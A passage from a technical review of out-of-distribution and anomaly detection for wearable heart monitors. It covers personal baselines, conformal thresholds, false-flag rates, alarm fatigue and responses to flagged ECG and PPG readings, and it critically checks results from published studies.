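| MIT-BIH: early ventricular beats | 0.85 | 55% |
| INCART: early atrial beats | 0.70 | 100% |

(The paper's wording for FPR95 swaps the familiar and unfamiliar beats, but its other figures fit the usual definition.)

The excellent result comes from very few people. Of the 1,331 unseen beats in the first test, 1,254 show right bundle branch block, and all of those come from one MIT-BIH recording, number 231. With only one patient, there is no way to tell whether the detector responded to bundle branch block or to something else about that patient's heart or electrodes. The second test was supposed to include left bundle branch block as well, but the ten test recordings contain no such beats.

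On INCART, the detector accepted every early atrial beat at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar beats. This is not surprising, because an early atrial beat often has an ordinary shape and stands out mainly because it comes too soon, and a window that holds about one beat leaves out most of the timing. The classifier's top probability did even worse, with an AUROC of 0.14, which means it was usually higher for the unseen beats than for the familiar ones. A longer window, or the interval since the previous beat as an extra input, would probably help more than a better score.

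Yu and colleagues also report an area under the precision-recall curve of 99.75% on INCART, only slightly above the score of about 99.4% that a detector would get by guessing at random. The random score is so high because this measure depends on how common each kind of beat is, and familiar beats make up 99.4% of the test.

Yu and colleagues report that clipping raised the AUROC for early ventricular beats from 0.54 to 0.85, but the 0.54 seems to be an error. Without clipping, the detector's error rate, averaged over familiar and unfamiliar beats, was 21.2%. Any detector with that error rate must have an AUROC of at least $1 - 2 \times 0.212 = 0.58$. FPR95 also hardly changed, from 57% without clipping to 55% with it, so clipping may have helped much less than the AUROCs suggest. Even the 0.85 is probably too high, since they tuned the clipping level on test data.

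### Long recordings and optical signals

Recordings from portable monitors are closer to wearable use, but research on them has focused on uncertainty about known rhythms. Rahman, Rivolta and colleagues (2026) compared 11 ways of estimating uncertainty on ten-second windows from Holter monitors in *Uncertainty estimation of deep learning models for atrial fibrillation detection*. They trained networks to separate atrial fibrillation from other rhythms on recordings of 84 patients from one database, then tested them on 23 patients from another.

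All 11 methods performed much worse on a database they weren't trained on. On new patients from the training database, each method recognised at least 93% of the windows without atrial fibrillation. On the other database, they recognised between 58% and 76%. The method that had done best at first, a "packed ensemble" that fits four small networks into one, fell from 99.4% to 58.1%, mislabelling about 17,600 windows of normal rhythm there as atrial fibrillation. An ordinary network with no uncertainty method reached 75.2%, better than most of the alternatives.

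This is a test of changed recording conditions, with no unseen diseases. Rahman and colleagues also let the networks reject low-confidence windows, and found that stricter thresholds improved the accuracy of the remaining answers. But their counts of rejected windows come from the training database. It would be more useful to know whether low confidence identifies the 17,600 errors on the other database. The packed ensemble's probabilities were also less reliable there, with the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy growing from 0.7 to 9.7 percentage points.

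Rahman and colleagues used a milder noise test than Ibrahim and colleagues did. They added random noise of equal strength at all frequencies, reasoning that standard filters remove most other interference. But those filters leave in much of the interference from electrode motion, so a network that copes with this random noise may still fail when a patch comes loose.

None of these heart studies tested PPG, so their AUROCs shouldn't be applied to a watch's optical sensor. An unseen bundle branch block changes the shape of the QRS complex, which the optical signal doesn't contain. If the pulse remains regular and strong, a PPG detector may have almost nothing to detect. Movement often causes visible disturbances in the optical signal, so a detector on a watch might catch many unusable windows but miss nearly all unseen diseases of this kind.

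## Comparing a reading with the patient's own history

A detector with a personal baseline compares each reading with the patient's own earlier readings instead of with the training data. For a single number such as resting heart rate, the simplest score is the reading's distance from the patient's mean, divided by the patient's standard deviation. This corrects both errors of the population detector described earlier, which flagged one patient all day for a usual rate of 95 beats a minute and missed another patient's rise from 48 to 66.

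A high score on the new measure suggests that something about the patient has changed, but it doesn't show whether the reading is unlike those of the training patients, which would be a reason to distrust the classifier. For example, a patient with Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome may have the same unusual waveform every day. A personal baseline will accept that waveform even though the classifier is still unfamiliar with it. A personal baseline therefore can't replace a detector that compares readings with the training data.

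### A running mean and spread

A device doesn't need to store all of a patient's readings to keep a baseline. It can update a running average $b$ with each new day's value $x_t$:

$$b_t = b_{t-1} + w\,(x_t - b_{t-1})$$

With a weight $w$ of 0.1, the latest day contributes 10% of the average, the day before 9%, and the last seven days together about half. A larger weight makes the baseline adapt faster to new readings and reduces the influence of older ones sooner.

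Past episodes of illness can distort both the average and the spread. Suppose a patient's heart rate usually varies with an SD of 3 beats per minute, but an arrhythmia raises it by 30 in a tenth of the readings. If the baseline includes those readings, its mean rises by 3 and its SD grows to about 9.5. A 3-SD limit is then about 31.5 beats per minute above the patient's usual rate, so the detector doesn't flag a typical reading from the arrhythmia. The median, and a spread calculated from the middle half of the readings, would change little.

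Such baselines are best known for detecting infections. Alavi, Bogu and colleagues enrolled 3,318 people for *Real-time alerting system for COVID-19 and other stress events using wearable data* (2021), most of whom shared data from a smartwatch or fitness tracker. Their main algorithm, NightSignal, uses the median of a wearer's past overnight resting heart rates as the baseline and sends a red alert when the rate is raised on successive nights.

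Of the 84 participants who had COVID-19 and enough data, 67 (80%) received an alert before or on the day their symptoms began, or by the day of diagnosis if they had no symptoms. For people with symptoms, the first signs came a median of three days before symptoms began. Fifty of the 84 had tested positive before they joined the study, so the researchers analysed their data retrospectively.

The 80% figure is probably too high, because it counts any alert in the preceding 21 days, and people without COVID-19 averaged 1.15 alert days over the same length of time. If those alerts came in runs of about three and a half days, like the ones uninfected participants annotated, roughly a third of uninfected people would have had at least one alert by chance. If they fell on independent days, about two thirds would have. One participant without symptoms got an alert 19 days before diagnosis, which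 may have been unrelated to the infection. The average number of alert days is better evidence. It was 3.42 for infected people, about three times as high as for the others.

Uninfected participants most often linked their alerts to stress, intense exercise and alcohol. Travel, a long stay at a different altitude and vaccination could also trigger alerts. These were false alerts for COVID-19, but in many cases the wearer's heart rate really had risen above its norm. Outside infection periods, 12.3% of daily results were red, which would mean about 45 red days a year. The average of 1.15 in 21 days implies only 20 a year, perhaps because many days had no data.

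Personal baselines seem to work better than a single limit for everyone. The review *Artificial intelligence in infection surveillance* reports that standardising resting heart rate for each person predicted flu-like illness significantly better than fixed thresholds did.

### A detector fitted to the first minutes

A waveform needs a richer baseline than a mean and a spread. Yamaç, Duman and colleagues (2022), in *A Personalized Zero-Shot ECG Arrhythmia Monitoring System*, took each patient's normal beats from the first five minutes of a recording and learned 20 basic shapes that can be added together to rebuild them. The score of a later beat is the part that these shapes cannot rebuild:

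$$s(x) = \lVert x - D\hat{a} \rVert^2$$

Here the columns of $D$ are the 20 shapes and $\hat{a}$ contains the best amount of each. This is much like the autoencoder's score, except that the model learns from only one patient's beats.

On 34 recordings from the MIT-BIH database, the score had an AUROC of 0.97 for separating abnormal from normal beats. With a threshold, it found 79.4% of abnormal beats, and 77.9% of its flags were correct. Yamaç and colleagues got better results by combining the score with a classifier. They trained the classifier on the patient's normal beats and on beats from other patients, which they had mathematically reshaped to resemble the new patient's. The combined system found 93.7% of abnormal beats, and 91.9% of its flags were correct.

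The reshaping helped most when a patient's usual beats differed from those of most other patients. Patient 232, for example, normally has right bundle branch block. A classifier that used other patients' beats unchanged found 24% of this patient's abnormal beats, while one that used the reshaped beats found 66%, with hardly any more false alarms.

These results leave out some of the hardest patients. The researchers excluded four recordings with pacemakers and ten more because the beats varied too much. A five-minute baseline will probably fail for patients whose normal beats vary a lot. The researchers also used the database's labels to remove abnormal beats from the first five minutes, which a new device couldn't do.

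Other researchers follow the distance from a personal baseline over time. *Motif-based morphology signatures for interpretable ECG screening and monitoring* (2026) measures how far recurring beat shapes move from the patient's baseline and reports moderate differences between mostly normal and abnormal recordings. *Trajectory Analysis of ECG Motif Dynamics* (2026) applies the same idea to the hours before ventricular fibrillation.

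### A threshold for each patient

The same score can mean different things in different patients, so Yamaç and colleagues also set a separate threshold for each patient. They fit one curve to the scores of the patient's normal beats and another to the scores of the reshaped abnormal beats, then classify a new beat by which curve makes its score more likely.

Suppose abnormal beats score 0.40 on average, with an SD of 0.15. Scores for normal beats follow an exponential distribution, with a mean of 0.05 in a patient with steady beats and 0.10 in one whose beats vary more. The curves for normal and abnormal beats cross at about 0.16 for the steady patient and 0.21 for the other. A threshold of 0.16 for both patients would flag about 4% of the steady patient's normal beats and 20% of the other's. Raising the second patient's threshold to 0.21 reduces the 20% to 12%. That is still three times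 the steady patient's rate, because the second patient's normal and abnormal scores overlap more.

An individual threshold would also help with the two seizure patients described earlier, whose heart rates each rose by 30 beats per minute. These rises are 10 and 7.5 SD above the patients' own resting norms, so a personal 3-SD limit would flag both seizures. It would also flag both patients when they climb stairs. Raising the limit above a patient's largest ordinary increase would prevent those false alarms, but it would still detect seizures only if they raise the rate more than activity does. If a patient's rate rises by 40 beats on the stairs and 30 in a seizure, no threshold on heart rate alone can flag the seizure without also flagging the stairs.

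### A classifier adjusted to the patient

A manufacturer can also adjust the classifier to the patient. The usual method, published in 2016 by Kiranyaz, Ince and Gabbouj, trains a small neural network for each patient on 245 beats from other people and the labelled beats from the patient's first five minutes. Malik, Devecioglu and colleagues (2021), in *Real-Time Patient-Specific ECG Classification by 1D Self-Operational Neural Networks*, kept this method but used a more flexible type of artificial neuron. The next table gives results on all 44 MIT-BIH recordings from patients without pacemakers. The figures from Malik and colleagues are the best of five training runs.

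| Classifier | Supraventricular beats found | Supraventricular labels correct | Ventricular beats found | Ventricular labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiranyaz and colleagues, 2016 | 60.3% | 63.5% | 93.9% | 90.6% |
| Malik and colleagues, 2021 | 61.7% | 74.8% | 91.8% | 95.7% |

(The abstract of the newer paper gives an F1 score of 76.6% for supraventricular beats. The figures in the table work out at 67.6%, so the abstract probably has two digits the wrong way round.)

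Zahid and colleagues tested the newer network without training it on any beats from the test patients. It found 44.0% of supraventricular beats, and 64.5% of its supraventricular labels were correct. So the patient's own beats seem to help, although the tests with and without them used different recordings. But Zahid and colleagues' own general classifier, also trained without data from the test patients, found 83.4% of supraventricular beats and did better on them than both patient-specific classifiers. One of its inputs, the ratio of neighbouring beat intervals, is in effect a personal baseline two intervals long. Much of the benefit of personal data may therefore be available without a separate classifier for each patient.

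That would avoid the need for somebody to label the beats, which is the main practical problem. Malik and colleagues' method needs roughly 250 to 450 labelled beats from each new patient. Ding and colleagues call manual labelling a significant limitation, particularly for long recordings. A healthy new user may also have no abnormal beats to label.

Silva, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Prototype Head Adaptation for On-Device ECG Personalization on PSoC 6*, tested how much adapting a heartbeat classifier to a patient helps with and without abnormal examples. Their network runs on a small chip and assigns each beat to the nearer of two averages, one for normal beats and one for abnormal beats. Recalculating both averages from ten labelled beats of each kind raised the F1 score from 0.646 to 0.797. Recalculating only the normal average raised it from 0.649 to 0.699, about a third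 of the improvement. A device can collect normal beats during ordinary wear, but it still needs a way to confirm that they are normal.

*Transport What Shares the Conduction Pathway* (Kim, 2026) uses no labels from the patient. Its software picks out beats from the first five minutes of the recording that are probably normal and measures how they differ from normal beats in the training data. It then shifts its reference points for normal and supraventricular beats by that difference. Both kinds of beat usually spread through the ventricles by the same route, so a difference in one should apply to the other. The software doesn't shift the reference point for ventricular beats because they take another route.

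In a final test on chest-patch recordings from 493 patients, the average F1 score for supraventricular and ventricular beats rose from 34.5% to 48.7%. False ventricular alarms fell from 41 to 13 an hour, which is still more than 300 a day. The median recording, though, had about 1.2 an hour. Of the 451 patients whose scores Kim could compare, 87 had lower scores after the adjustment.

Kim, who works for the company HUINNO, also tested whether the adjustment was personal by applying a shift calculated from all the other patients, which should correct for the device but not the person. This shared shift gave only 0.5 of the 14.1 points gained. On a different database it gave 72% of the gain, so an improvement after "personalisation" can be mostly a correction for new equipment.

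ADAPTOOD (Vavaroutas and colleagues) makes that kind of correction deliberately, adapting a trained classifier to a new dataset with a labelled sample of at most 1,000 recordings or beats. It first measures how far the new data lie from the old, then uses the result to decide how many of the network's layers to retrain. On a dataset of diseased and healthy hearts, accuracy reached 92.2%, compared with 87.5% for the best alternative. The headline gain in precision of 12.9 percentage points is over plain transfer learning, and the gain over the best alternative was 5 points.

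It isn't clear that measuring the distance works as intended. The paper describes retraining the model more extensively when the data are less familiar, but its formula does the opposite. With ten layers and a decay factor of 1, it retrains about eight layers at a distance of 0.2 and three at 0.8. ADAPTOOD also doesn't build a baseline for each patient. On the MIT-BIH data, the researchers drew the 1,000 beats at random and don't describe separating them by patient. Because the database covers only 47 people, the model may have adapted partly by learning the test patients' own heartbeats.

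### The first day, and a baseline recorded during illness

A patient has no personal baseline when they first put on the device. In the *COVID-19 Early Detection in Doctors and Healthcare Workers (CEDiD) study*, one participant tested positive on the first day, so had no earlier data for comparison. Two of the three algorithms from Alavi and colleagues missed an infection for a similar reason.

One remedy is to start from the population and move towards the patient as readings arrive:

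$$\hat{\mu}_i = \frac{n\,\bar{x} + k\,\mu}{n + k} \qquad k = \frac{\text{variance within a person}}{\text{variance between people}}$$

Here $\hat{\mu}_i$ is the estimated mean of patient $i$, $\bar{x}$ is the average of that patient's first $n$ daily values and $\mu$ is the population mean. In the Fitbit data described earlier, $k$ is only about 0.15, because people differ from each other much more than each person varies from day to day. After one day at 48 beats a minute, the patient's estimated mean is about 50. Allowing for the remaining uncertainty in that estimate, a 3-SD upper limit on the second day would be about 63, so a rise to 66 would trigger a flag.

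The spread takes longer to learn. A standard deviation estimated from one week of daily values has a typical error of 29%, which falls to 13% with a month of values. An ECG monitor records hundreds of beats in five minutes, but if the patient is sitting in a clinic the whole time, the baseline doesn't include sleep or exercise.

The patient may also be sick during the early readings, since many people start monitoring because they have symptoms. Suppose someone with a usual rate of 65 beats per minute and an SD of 3 starts during a fever that adds 18 beats. The baseline settles at 83, and recovery looks like an abnormal drop of 6 SD. If the baseline stays fixed, a second fever of the same size looks normal. A running average with a weight of 0.1 reduces the error to about 2 beats within three weeks of recovery.

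This problem may have affected the CEDiD study, which compared heart rates in the week before a positive test with the week after. It found no significant difference, and in seven of the eight people with both measurements, the average heart rate was lower after the test. Some participants may already have been infected during the "before" week. The study also used heart rates from the whole day, so people who rested at home after a positive test could have had lower averages even while ill.

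### A slow disease that becomes normal

The running average that recovers from a bad start also adapts to a disease that develops slowly. Suppose a patient's resting heart rate rises by 0.5 beats a day and the device updates its baseline with a weight of 0.1. Let $g_t$ be the gap between today's rate and the baseline from the day before. Each day the baseline closes a tenth of the gap, and the disease adds another half beat:

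$$g_{t+1} = 0.9\,g_t + 0.5$$

The gap stops growing when the two effects balance, at $0.5/0.1 = 5$ beats. Starting from zero, it reaches 3.3 beats after 10 days, 4.4 after 20 and 4.9 after 40. With a standard deviation of 3 beats, a 3-SD alarm needs a gap of more than 9. The rise alone therefore never sets off the alarm, even though the patient's heart rate rises by 20 beats in 40 days.

Real heart rates also vary randomly from day to day, so a few readings would exceed the limit. If that variation has an SD of 3, the detector would produce about two isolated flags over the 40 days. A rule that requires two raised nights in a row would usually produce none. If the device also updates the SD, detection becomes harder because the device counts the trend as variation. Over 30 days, a rise of half a beat a day increases an SD of 3 to about 5.3, which moves the limit from 9 beats to almost 16.

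A steady rise of $r$ beats a day produces a gap of $r/w$. With these settings, the alarm catches a rise only if it is faster than 0.9 beats a day. With a weight of 0.02, the alarm would catch the slower rise on day 23, but the baseline would take 34 days instead of 7 to get halfway to a new normal level.

A better solution is to keep a fixed early baseline and a population limit alongside the moving baseline. The table shows the result of each check on the smooth rise, using the earlier population limit of 84.6 beats a minute.

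| Check | Patient who starts at 60 | Patient who starts at 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Moving baseline, weight 0.1 | No alarm in 40 days | No alarm in 40 days |
| Fixed early baseline, limit 9 beats above it | Day 19 | Day 19 |
| Population limit of 84.6 | No alarm in 40 days | Day 30 |

The fixed baseline is the most useful check here if the patient was well when the device recorded it. If the patient was already ill, the population limit may still catch a rate that is high for anyone. The moving baseline is still useful for detecting sudden changes.

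The extra checks bring back some of the false flags that personal baselines were meant to remove. If a patient without disease becomes less fit and their heart rate settles 6 beats per minute higher, the moving baseline produces less than one flag on average before it adapts. The fixed baseline flags about 16% of days from then on, or 58 days a year, compared with one day every two years before the change. The population limit is even worse for the patient whose heart rate is usually 95, producing a flag nearly every day.

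Kim's experiments show a similar problem on real recordings. One version of the software compared the intervals between beats with those in the first five minutes, and another compared them with the local ten-beat median. In two recordings where the heart rate later rose, the first version mislabelled 279 and 686 normal beats as supraventricular, while the second mislabelled 8 and 48.

Resetting the fixed baseline after a harmless change would stop most of these flags. A doctor should approve the reset, because software that automatically reset the baseline whenever the heart rate stayed high would again include the effects of a slowly developing disease in the baseline.

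## Thresholds, false flags and what happens to a flagged reading

A monitor that scores 8,640 windows a day produces many false flags even if its error rate is small. Suppose ten of those windows are truly unfamiliar and the detector catches five of them. If its threshold accepts 95% of familiar windows, it flags the other 5%, or about 432 of the 8,630 familiar windows. Only 5 of the day's 437 flags, about 1%, are then correct.

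Catching half is optimistic for an unseen disease. If scores follow bell curves with equal spread, as in the earlier estimates, catching half at this threshold requires an AUROC of about 0.88. The highest AUROC for an unseen disease in tests by Ibrahim and colleagues was 0.81.

The manufacturer can limit false flags to five a day by choosing a stricter threshold that accepts 99.94% of familiar windows. On the same assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 0.99, typical for unusable signals, would still catch about half of those signals. A detector with an AUROC of 0.81 would catch about 2% of unfamiliar windows, down from 34%. This threshold makes false flags tolerable and can still work for noise, but it would miss nearly all unseen diseases.

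Spending ten seconds on each of the 437 flags would take 73 minutes a day for one patient. Over 1,000 days, the detector would produce about 432,000 false flags, compared with 12 false reports of critical arrhythmias from the software that Johnson and colleagues tested.

### Requiring several flags in a row

One remedy is to send an alert only after three flagged windows in a row. If errors were independent, three in a row would have a probability of 0.05³, or 0.000125. A day has 8,638 places where such a run could start, so the rule would give about one false alert a day.

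But errors aren't independent, because most of their causes last longer than ten seconds. A loose electrode stays loose until someone presses it back, and a walk to the shops can span a hundred windows. If every false flag has a 50% chance of being followed immediately by another, the expected number of runs rises from 1 to 108. If all 432 false flags come from a single 72-minute walk, 430 runs remain. Merging consecutive flags would help much more in that case, because the whole walk would produce only one alert.

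Errors also cluster in particular patients. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* covers every alarm from 461 intensive care patients over 31 days, and nurse researchers checked 12,671 of the arrhythmia alarms by hand. One patient produced 5,725 of these, or 45%. They had left bundle branch block and very small QRS complexes in most leads, so the monitor kept missing heartbeats. Waiting for more alarms doesn't help with this patient, or with the earlier one whose heart rate is usually 95.

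The rule also misses short events. An event has to last more than ten seconds to overlap three consecutive windows, so a four-second pause can't trigger an alert on its own, however unusual it looks. In the intensive care study, leaving out one patient whose implanted device stopped 334 episodes, there were 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia. Only 25 of those episodes lasted ten seconds or more, so the rule would have missed the other 143.

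Most of those short runs needed no treatment, according to the guideline the study cites. But all 12 episodes of 30 seconds or more were life-threatening. They occurred in six patients, five of whom died. The researchers therefore considered it "too extreme" to wait 30 seconds, the length of three full windows, before sounding an alarm.

### Conformal calibration

A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar readings in one test may accept a different share later. Conformal calibration provides a guarantee, under one assumption. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe the basic procedure. The manufacturer sets aside $n$ familiar readings that played no part in training the detector, and the detector scores each of them. A new reading $x$ with score $s(x)$ then gets a p-value:

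$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n + 1}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of calibration reading $i$, and # counts the calibration readings that score at least as high as the new one. The system flags the new reading if its p-value is at most $\alpha$, the false-flag rate the manufacturer will tolerate.

With 99 calibration readings and an $\alpha$ of 0.05, the system flags a new reading only if it ranks among the top five of the 100. If the new reading is familiar and differs from the calibration readings only in arriving later, every rank is equally likely, so it has a 5% chance of being flagged. This assumption, called exchangeability, is that shuffling the order of the readings would not change their joint probability.

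The guarantee holds for any detector, even one that assigns scores at random, so it doesn't limit how many unfamiliar readings get through. Even with the guarantee, an $\alpha$ of 5% isn't a sensible choice, since it allows 432 false flags a day. Allowing only five a day requires an $\alpha$ of 5/8,640. With $n$ calibration readings, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so the detector needs at least 1,727 of them to flag anything at that threshold.

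The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the manufacturer might have collected. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) notes that it need not hold for the particular set in use. With 99 independent calibration readings and an $\alpha$ of 0.05, about one set in ten gives an actual false-flag rate above 8%, or roughly 690 a day. All later p-values share the same calibration set, as *Beyond Validity* (2026) points out, so an unlucky set affects them all.

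*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes how to fix this by tightening the cut-off until the false-flag rate stays below $\alpha$ with a chosen probability. For 99 calibration readings and a probability of 90%, the system would flag only the top two of 100 instead of the top five. It would also miss more unfamiliar readings, but a larger calibration set reduces the number of extra misses.

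A clinic may care more about the share of flags that are wrong, known as the false discovery rate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls this share at a tolerated level $\alpha$. It sorts a batch of $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $k\alpha/m$, and flags the $k$ readings with the smallest p-values.

Suppose the clinic accepts that, on average, 20% of flags will be false, and the system should flag exactly the five unfamiliar windows among the day's 8,640. Their p-values must be at most 5 × 0.2 / 8,640, or 1/8,640. This requires at least 8,639 calibration readings, and with that minimum, each window would have to score higher than all of them. Few unseen diseases are likely to produce such high scores. The procedure also needs the whole batch, so the flags would arrive at the end of the day. Hennhöfer and colleagues note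 that versions that decide immediately are more conservative in practice.

### New patients and correlated windows

Exchangeability is a strong assumption for a wearable, because one wearer's windows resemble each other more than they resemble anyone else's. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) adapts conformal methods to repeated measurements, using a form of exchangeability that accounts for grouped data. If each patient is a group, the guarantee can cover a reading from a new patient, but only on average over patients. If the detector always flags the everyday waveform of 5 patients in 100 and never falsely flags the other 95, the average false-flag rate is exactly 5%, but each of those five patients gets 8,640 false flags a day.

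In *Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings*, Chatterjee, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested four conformal methods on brain recordings. The methods produce prediction sets, which are lists of labels that should include the right one with a chosen probability. Their calibration relies on the same assumption. On a task with six labels, all four methods fell well short of that probability when the test patients were new.

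One result casts some doubt on the experiment, though. When the researchers mixed all patients' samples at random, the standard method's sets included the right label only 53% of the time, against a target of 80%. Random mixing should make the samples exchangeable, so such a large shortfall suggests a separate problem in the data or the software.

A device could also calibrate its threshold partly on data from its wearer. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) allows for some initial observations from the new group, here the wearer, in addition to the data from earlier groups. But consecutive windows are correlated, so they contain less information than independent ones would. If the signal hardly changes within ten minutes, a day's 8,640 windows provide about as much information as 144 independent ones. A threshold calibrated while the wearer is asleep will probably flag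 far more than 5% of windows once the wearer is walking around.

Correlation can also mislead a detector that combines several p-values. *CODiT* (2022), a conformal detector for time series, computes several p-values for each window and combines them with Fisher's method, which requires them to be independent. Five independent p-values of 0.1 combine to about 0.01. If the five are nearly copies of one another, the correct combined value is still about 0.1, so the detector's value would be about ten times too small and would overstate the evidence.

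Other kinds of guarantee have the same weakness. *Computationally lightweight classifiers with frequentist bounds on predictions* (Murali, Rojas and Baumann, 2026) derives limits on how far a classifier's probabilities can be from the true ones. The classifier labels more than 96% of MIT-BIH beats correctly. The limits are wide for a heartbeat with few similar training beats, so a monitor could flag such beats. But the limits assume that all beats are independent draws from one distribution, which successive beats from one patient are not.

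### Four responses to a flag

A monitor can respond to a flag in four main ways, which differ in cost and delay.

| Response | Delay | Main cost | Works badly when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record again | About 30 seconds for a watch ECG, once the wearer responds | Little money, but it interrupts the wearer | The event is over, its cause is permanent or the wearer is unconscious |
| Withhold the label | None | No answer for that window | The reading was dangerous |
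| Send to a clinician | Minutes to days, depending on staffing | Staff time and battery power | There are hundreds of flags a day |
| Raise an alarm | Seconds | Worry, lost sleep and lost trust | Most alarms are false |

Repeating a recording makes most sense when the flagged reading is noisy. In Bench (2026), *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences*, adding random noise to PPG signals raised the share of segments wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation from 2.7% to 24.4%. A cleaner second recording could prevent many such errors. Bench treats a repeat reading as having almost no downside, but acknowledges that a full model would have to include whether it resolves the uncertainty and whether the delay affects treatment.

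*Diagnostic Accuracy of Wearable ECG Devices for Atrial Fibrillation and ST-Segment Changes*, a systematic review, describes a study in which an Apple Watch could not classify 27.9% of first recordings. The watch's sensitivity for atrial fibrillation was 94.6% when patients could repeat an inconclusive recording, and 66.2% when the researchers counted unclassifiable recordings as errors.

These patients were waiting for an electric shock to restore their normal rhythm, so their atrial fibrillation was probably still present during the second recording. An arrhythmia that lasts one minute may have ended by then. The second recording would be correctly labelled normal, but if it replaced the first, it could falsely reassure the wearer. The monitor should therefore keep the flagged recording and its time, even if the next one looks normal.

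### Withholding the label

Withholding a label can stop a wrong answer from misleading someone, but it doesn't help a patient who needs treatment. A patient with a run of ventricular tachycardia goes untreated if a classifier labels it as normal, and also if a detector rejects the window and nobody looks at it. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that a correctly rejected recording with an unseen disease "remains clinically unresolved", although their accuracy measure counts it the same as a correct diagnosis.

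Bench's cost model shows how easily an evaluation can leave these patients out. A false positive costs \$690, for a confirmatory patch and a doctor's review. A missed case costs \$2,471 for patients with a 5.5% annual risk of stroke, which is that risk multiplied by the cost of treating a stroke. If a segment has a probability $p$ of atrial fibrillation, the expected cost is

$$690\,(1-p) \ \text{ for a positive label} \qquad 2{,}471\,p \ \text{ for a negative label}$$

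A positive label has a lower expected cost than a negative one when $p$ is above about 0.22. The system then rejects the predictions with the highest expected cost. Averaged over different rejection rates, its accepted predictions cost 13.2% less than those of a system that rejects the least confident predictions. The reduction is 3.5% at a stroke risk of 2.5%, and it disappears with moderate noise. Part of the reduction comes from moving the cut-off for a positive label, which was 0.5 in the confidence-based system.

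When the system rejects half of all predictions, though, the rejected half contains 2,039 of the 5,797 segments with atrial fibrillation, or 35%. Rejecting by confidence discards about two thirds of the segments with atrial fibrillation. The calculation includes no penalty for rejecting these segments. Bench calls it a toy model and assumes that a rejection can trigger a repeat reading, but if nobody takes one, those cases remain undetected.

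The same issue affects studies of classifiers that decline uncertain recordings. *A Novel Deep Ensemble Method for Selective Classification of Electrocardiograms* (2024) used the AliveCor recordings from the 2017 competition. Declining uncertain cases raised the share of recordings with atrial fibrillation that were detected from 83.5% to 92.8%, and the share of other recordings correctly ruled out from 98.4% to 99.7%. If declining alone produced the first increase, the classifier must have declined at least a tenth of the recordings with atrial fibrillation, and it detected no more of them than before if the declined ones count as undetected.

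Consumer devices already withhold a label from many recordings, some of which show disease. *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow-Up Strategy After AF Ablation* examined 1,093 recordings that patients sent in after a procedure to treat atrial fibrillation. The watch did not label 342 of them (31%) as either normal or atrial fibrillation. For 119 of these, it reported only a high heart rate. Experts found atrial fibrillation in 68 of those 119 and another fast atrial rhythm in 7. The 31% share is probably lower in everyday use, because patients in the study were less likely to send recordings that the watch labelled normal.

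### Sending the reading to a clinician

Doctors can read most of the recordings that consumer devices can't. The BASEL Wearable Study, *Clinical Validation of 5 Direct-to-Consumer Wearable Smart Devices to Detect Atrial Fibrillation* (2023), tested five devices on 201 patients at a cardiology centre, including 62 with atrial fibrillation.

| Device | Inconclusive | Atrial fibrillation found | Other rhythms correctly ruled out |
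|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Watch 6 | 18% | 85% | 75% |
| Samsung Galaxy Watch 3 | 17% | 85% | 75% |
| Withings ScanWatch | 24% | 58% | 75% |
| Fitbit Sense | 21% | 66% | 79% |
| AliveCor KardiaMobile | 26% | 79% | 69% |

According to the study's abstract, doctors who manually reviewed 969 inconclusive recordings identified the rhythm in 955 (99%). But the rates in the table imply that only about 205 recordings were inconclusive, so the 969 must include many that the devices had classified. If the 14 recordings that doctors couldn't read were all among the 205, doctors identified the rhythm in about 93% of the inconclusive recordings. This agrees well with the Apple Watch study in the systematic review, where a physician's reading reduced the share of unclassifiable recordings from 27.9% to 1.6%.

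Review is less reliable for harder questions. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the recordings with the highest uncertainty were difficult for cardiologists too.

The larger obstacle is the number of flags. It is feasible to read one inconclusive recording per patient, but not 437 windows per patient every day. The review *From wrist to heart* reports that most studies don't specify who interprets the results or how often. Recordings often arrive as PDF files by email or manual upload, and nobody has tested proposals such as nurse-led triage in prospective studies.

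Transmitting rejected windows also uses battery power. In the hypertrophy test by Ibrahim and colleagues, the two-stage system would use twice as much energy if it sent every rejected window and each transmission took about 32 millijoules.

### Alarms and alarm fatigue

An alarm is the fastest response, and for an unconscious patient it is the only useful one, if it reaches someone else. But alarms only work if people take them seriously. Hospitals have long struggled with alarm fatigue, in which frequent alarms desensitise staff, who start to ignore or silence them. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* describes a death in 2010 that followed repeated alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

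In the study, each intensive care bed produced an average of 187 audible alarms a day, and 88.8% of the arrhythmia alarms that the researchers checked were false. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, a later study of intensive care monitors, cites false alarm rates of 86% to 99.5% and 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day. A wearable that sounded an alarm for each of its 437 flags would exceed that daily range, and nobody would be at the bedside to check the alarms.

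In 91% of the hospital's false alarms for a stopped heart, at least one lead showed visible heartbeats, so software that compared all seven leads could have prevented most of them. A single-lead patch can't make this comparison. A watch might compare its ECG with its optical pulse signal instead, although movement can disturb both.

Better settings would also have helped. One patient with persistent atrial fibrillation averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days, many of them because the patient's heart rate of 130 to 135 kept exceeding the default limit of 130. Nurses could have raised the limit but didn't. Only a third of patients with pacemakers had the monitor's pacemaker mode switched on, which suggests that asking about pacemakers at setup won't be enough unless someone checks the answer.

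The researchers recommend that monitors detect repeated alarms and prompt staff to adjust the settings. A wearable could similarly send a recurring waveform to a clinician once. If the clinician judges it harmless, the device could stop flagging it but still flag departures from it. The device could then reserve immediate alarms for flags that come with signs of an emergency, such as no detectable pulse in a wearer who has stopped moving.

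## The safety argument for flagging, premise by premise

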